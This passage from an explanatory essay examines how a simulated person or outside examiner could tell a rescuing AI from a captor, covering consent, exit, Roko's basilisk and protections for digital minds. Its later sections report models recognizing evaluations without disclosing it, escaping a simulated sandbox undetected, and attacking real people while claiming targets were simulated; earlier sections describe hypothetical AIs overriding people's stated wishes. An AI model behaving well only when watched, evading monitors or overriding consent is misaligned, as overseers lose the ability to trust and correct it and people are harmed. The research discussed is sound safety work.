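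| Consent | She agreed to be there, knew the relevant facts, and the operator did not shape her wishes to get that answer |
| Exit | She can move to a computer the operator does not control, or have every copy of herself deleted |
| Truth | The operator tells her what it knows about where she is, who runs the computer and whether she is a copy |
| Inspection | People the operator does not control can examine the computer and talk to her in private |

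### Happiness without a person

A commenter on the forum version of Turchin's proposal suggested that rescuers could save more victims by merging everyone they rescued into a single state of mind, though each person would lose their identity. This state would involve as little suffering and require as little computation as possible, and the commenter compared it to nirvana or deep sleep. Benevolent AIs in different universes could also guess that the others would choose the same state, which would help them cooperate without communicating.

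The merged state would pass a welfare test that measured only pain. Another participant objected that one eternal bliss for everybody was close to death. The commenter agreed that merging would be the death of the person, but thought an AI that cared more about reducing suffering than about preserving people might do it anyway.

The proposal also conflicts with Turchin's own rule of identity, under which a later moment continues the captive only if it includes her memories. A blissful state with no memories continues nobody, so the rescuers would have created something happy and left every captive where she was. The commenter answers by supposing that a dying mind loses its memories until it is indistinguishable from a newly forming mind, then continues as that mind. By that reasoning, the captive might equally continue as a newborn animal, which few people would call a rescue.

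*Friendship Is Optimal*, a 2012 online novella by the writer Iceman, is a harder case because the people in it remain individuals. A superintelligence called CelestAI, instructed to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies", uploads them into a virtual world where they live as cartoon ponies and are mostly very happy. CelestAI may upload only people who agree to it, but it is far better at persuading people than they are at resisting, and life outside gets worse as more of their neighbours leave. It also creates new ponies to be their friends, each a full person designed to fit into somebody else's life.

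### Agreement that the operator has arranged

CelestAI's made-to-order friends are glad to exist, but CelestAI made them that way, so their approval is poor evidence that it treats them well. Bostrom and Shulman think nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if it can give it, but they don't think consent is enough, because an operator can engineer it. Also, if one unusually compliant person could copy herself to meet demand for her labour, the result might be an enormous exploited class whose members had all consented.

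Requiring consent in advance would also rule out every honest rescue, because the rescuers can't reach the captive before they copy her. Doctors have the same problem with unconscious patients, and they usually treat them without waiting for consent. The right choice is less clear for people who have already refused.

Turchin gives two answers. In one passage, the AI does not create minds that would not want to be resurrected. In another, he repeats his argument that if a person refuses resurrection, a larger share of her possible revivals will be by hostile AIs. He concludes that a benevolent AI should probably not take her refusal literally, and should work out what she would want if she understood this.

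But she may understand it and still care only about the number of hostile revivals, which refusing does not raise. In that case, an AI that correctly worked out her wishes would leave her dead. A captor could also use Turchin's argument to claim that anyone who refuses would agree if they knew more.

Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines an AI that disagrees with people in the other direction. It fully respects human values and reasons about morality better than humans do. By studying people and animals, it discovers that their lives contain much more suffering than they notice. It also concludes that preventing suffering is more urgent than creating happiness, and that nobody can suffer from not existing. It therefore decides that it would be best if no more conscious beings came into existence on Earth. It thinks people reject this only because evolution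 has given them an "existence bias", a readiness to do almost anything to stay alive.

Metzinger offers this as a thought experiment, not a prediction, and says that people who hold such views generally recommend having no more children and do not recommend killing anyone. His AI could therefore be truthful, use no force and leave nobody in pain. It would still be acting without people's consent, and Metzinger expects humanity to declare war on it immediately. Turchin's AI treats a refusal to live again as a mistake, while Metzinger's treats the wish to go on living as one. Both claim to know what people would want if they were better informed.

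In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor doubts that such claims have a single correct answer. An AI that infers people's preferences from their behavior will never conclude that they are biased. One that works out what they would want on reflection has to resolve contradictions in their preferences, which it could do in many ways. The AI's conclusion therefore depends partly on which method its builders choose.

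Gloor thinks people might accept a shocking conclusion if the AI could eventually persuade them by argument, without trickery. This is a better standard than Turchin's because the person herself decides, but it is difficult to apply because someone debating a superintelligence might be unable to tell a good argument from a trick. Gloor prefers another possibility that Metzinger mentions, in which the AI improves people's lives by changing how their brains produce suffering. Many more people could support that, but an AI with that ability can also change what people agree to.

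### Whether she can leave

An operator could avoid guessing what she would have wanted by letting her leave once she was awake. According to a review by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics programme, Nathan Rourke holds in his book *Mind Crime* (2025) that the ability to die should be a fundamental right for digital minds. Such a right would prevent what Story calls a trap situation, a permanently unbearable life that its owner cannot end.

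Turchin offers less than this. He expects that an AI could usually solve the problem behind a person's wish to die, such as humiliation, unrequited love or intense pain. Help often works for people in despair today, so trying it first makes sense. For extreme cases, he suggests dividing the person into two personalities, one with the parts of her that want to live and the other with the parts that want to disappear. The AI would then switch off the second.

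Turchin's reason is that people have many parts with different goals, and not all of them want to die. But almost every serious decision goes against some part of the person who makes it. A woman who asks for a divorce may still love her husband, but nobody would respond by building a version of her that wants to stay. On Turchin's theory of identity, the surviving personality continues the person who asked to stop existing, so the AI has refused that person's request while appearing to grant it.

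A captor could use the same procedure to pass the consent and exit tests. It could divide a captive into a part that wants to leave and a part that doesn't, delete the first, and invite inspectors to interview the second, who would truthfully say that she wants to stay.

As a safeguard, Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved copy of a mind examine the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. Here, a copy from before the division could say whether the survivor still spoke for her. This works only if the operator runs the right copy and obeys it. The safeguard could also block changes that the later person is glad of. Story gives the example of having a first child, which people cannot fully imagine beforehand and which changes what they care about. A copy saved before the birth might veto becoming a parent.

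A simulated person will find it hard to confirm even a genuine exit from inside, so somebody outside has to check. If the operator says it has moved her to another computer, the place where she arrives could be another room in the same simulation. If it deletes her, she will not be there to know. If it restores her from a backup made before she asked to leave, she will not remember asking.

### Punishment in a good cause

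Roko's basilisk is named after Roko, a user who described it in 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded. Roko imagined a future AI that carries out humanity's considered wishes. More than 150,000 people die every day, so such an AI would want to have existed sooner. It might punish people who knew it could exist and did not do all they could to help create it, perhaps by tormenting simulated copies of them. Fear of this punishment was supposed to make people help. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for several years, which made it far better known.

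There is no good reason to fear the basilisk. Once the AI exists, punishing people cannot make it exist any earlier, so a benevolent AI would only add suffering by doing so. A policy of punishment could influence people before the AI exists only if they could predict it, and nobody today can predict a superintelligence's policies in that much detail. The threat also gains nothing if people ignore it, as almost everyone who hears of it does. It is also just as easy to imagine an AI that punishes the people who gave in.

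The basilisk is still useful for finding faults in the welfare test. If the threat did work, an examiner who added up everyone's welfare might pass the AI because of the lives it saved, even though it would be a captor to the person it punished. Judging each life separately avoids this mistake, but if the AI tormented someone for 1,000 years and then gave her a billion happy ones, her life as a whole would probably still count as good.

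Bostrom and Shulman propose a stricter standard, under which digital minds spend the overwhelming majority of their time above the point where life is neither good nor bad, and no time far below it. The basilisk fails this standard, as does any resurrection simulation that repeats extreme suffering. Turchin's rescue would also fail if the copies began in severe pain that faded gradually. A standard strict enough to exclude a punisher may therefore exclude some rescuers.

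### What she can learn from inside

Suppose a woman wakes up in a pleasant room and a voice tells her that she has been rescued. She thinks it equally likely that the operator is a rescuer or a captor. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, gives

odds of a captor afterwards = odds of a captor before × P(evidence | captor) / P(evidence | rescuer).

Good treatment is evidence of a rescue only if some captors would not have provided it. If a captor would have given her exactly the same day, the two probabilities on the right are equal and the odds stay at one to one, even after a thousand such days.

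Suppose some captors are impatient, with a 1% chance each day of giving themselves away by hurting her, while others are patient and imitate a rescuer perfectly for 100 years. Her estimate of the chance that she has been rescued then depends on how common she thinks patient captors are.

| Good days so far | Chance of a captor if all captors are impatient | If one captor in ten is patient | If all are patient |
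| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 27% | 30% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9% | 50% |
| 10,000 (27 years) | Almost zero | 9% | 50% |

In the third column, the chance stops falling at about 9%, because by then she has ruled out nearly all the impatient captors and cannot rule out the patient ones by seeing more good days. A patient captor would also give up very little by being kind for a century. If it meant to hold her for a million years, the century would be a ten-thousandth of the total, and the captor might think that losing hope would make her suffer more.

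If she accepted Turchin's estimate that benevolent AIs have a million times the resources of hostile ones, and thought she should count copies, she would start with much better odds of having been rescued. But his estimate is a guess, and nothing in the room could confirm it.

The question of which operator has her may not have a single answer. Turchin provisionally defines a person's identity as her uncertainty about where she is among all the copies that have the same information. On this definition, if a captor and a rescuer both run exactly the same day, she is in both places. The two copies become different people only when their experiences first differ, which is too late for either of them to act on the warning.

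Telling her the truth does not solve this, because a captor could also describe its computer accurately and admit that she is a copy, while lying only about its plans. Some rescuers might even begin with a lie. In Turchin's resurrection scheme, a religious person would first wake up in a staged afterlife. This might be gentler than an immediate explanation, but once she learned that the afterlife was staged, she would have good reason to doubt what the operator told her next.

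She also cannot fully trust her own reasoning. A rescuer would have to edit her memories to soften the memory of torture, and an operator that can do this could also change which arguments she finds convincing.

### What others can learn from outside

An outside examiner could compare what an operator says with what its computers do, and could test an AI before giving it any minds to look after. But an AI that recognizes a test has a reason to behave well whether or not it is benevolent. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

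Suppose a hostile AI behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test and always gives itself away when it doesn't. If it has an 80% chance of recognizing each test, and the tests are independent, it has about a 1% chance of passing 20 in a row. If it has a 96% chance of recognizing each one, its chance of passing all 20 is 44%. A benevolent AI would also pass, so in the second case a perfect record would only a little more than double the examiner's odds that the AI was benevolent.

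This calculation does not describe Mythos 5.2. Suspecting a test is different from correctly recognizing one, and the model might suspect one during ordinary use too. The finding is also not evidence that the model was hiding hostile motives. An AI that always suspected a test might behave well all the time. The danger would come when it was sure that nobody could be watching, as a superintelligence that ran the only computer in its universe could be.

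The blogger cheema (2026) discusses a more direct measure in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and that this affected a concrete choice, in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the models behaved better or worse as a result, which is what an examiner most needs to know.

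Examiners also cannot rely on a model to mention its suspicions. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

Watching what an AI does has limits too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI are weakening, some faster than they expected. A Chinese news report on their work, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes an experiment in which researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do. In the least protected version, when Mythos 5.2 tried to escape, it succeeded without setting off an alarm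 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs. The monitor could see the model's actions but not its written reasoning.

Bad behaviour is stronger evidence than good behaviour, even from an AI that thinks nothing around it is real. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, an earlier model called Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, whatever the model says about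 simulations.

That advice applies especially to an AI in charge of simulated minds. The AI could truthfully say that everyone in its care is only simulated, but that would not excuse hurting them.

Reading an AI's goals directly would be better than judging its behaviour, if inspectors could do it reliably. They would have to be very precise, because a rescuer and a tormentor could share nearly all their knowledge of suffering and differ only in whether their goal is to reduce it or increase it.

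### Protections for simulated minds

Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could create, imprison and abuse digital minds on a computer without anyone outside noticing. They think society will need to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could hold such minds, including privately owned computers, and that digital minds may need something like child protection services. An inspector could be a digital mind with full access to the computer. It would report whether a crime was taking place and then erase its memory of the visit, so the owner's legitimate secrets would stay private. Its code could be public so anyone could check how it worked.

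Rourke worries that digital minds might have no privacy even for their own thoughts, and an inspector looking for mind crime might have to read those thoughts. An operator could also use cryptography to hide from the inspector some of what its computers were doing.

Bostrom and Shulman also describe "treaty bots", AIs that enforce agreements between parties who don't trust each other. They suggest that the less sophisticated party could design the bot and the more sophisticated one inspect it, which makes it harder for either to hide something from the other. In an agreement with a superintelligence, humans would be the designers, and they probably could not build a bot capable of policing the superintelligence.

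Other proposals aim to prevent captors from obtaining minds at all. One online commenter who worries about s-risks wants strict controls on brain scans, similar to the digital locks on films and software, and guaranteed deletion. The commenter expects the US government to interrogate and imprison emulated people if it can, so the controls would have to work against states as well as criminals. Someone else replied by suggesting a kind of reverse cryonics organization, which would make sure that a dead person's brain and online records could not be recovered.

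Guaranteed deletion conflicts with another of Bostrom and Shulman's recommendations, that developers store enough information about today's most advanced AIs to reconstruct them later. They suggest that it might be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of an AI's running costs on this storage. Future people could then revive these AIs and give them better lives. But a stored mind can be stolen, and Bostrom and Shulman compare the piracy of digital minds to kidnapping. Letting each mind choose between storage and deletion would resolve the conflict for minds able to make that choice. Even then, an operator could show that one copy was gone but not that no others existed.

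Most of these protections depend on the operator's cooperation.

| Protection | Would it bind an honest operator? | Would it bind a captor? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules on consent and welfare | Yes | No |
| Veto by an earlier saved copy | Yes | No, since the captor chooses which copy to run and whether to obey it |
| Inspection of computers | Yes | Only if inspectors can find the computer and shut it down |
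| Controls on brain scans and personal data | Yes | Only until it gets the data, and not at all if it can generate minds at random |
| Guaranteed deletion | Yes | Only if every copy is gone before it can take one |

The measures in the last three rows could stop a human criminal, or an AI still weaker than the authorities. They would do little against a superintelligence that had already taken over, and nothing against one in another universe.

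Rules that only honest operators follow could even help captors, if the rules slowed the honest operators down. In AI development today, Bostrom and Shulman don't want the most ethically concerned companies or countries to adopt restrictions so heavy that they fall behind the rest. They would prefer everyone to adopt the restrictions together.
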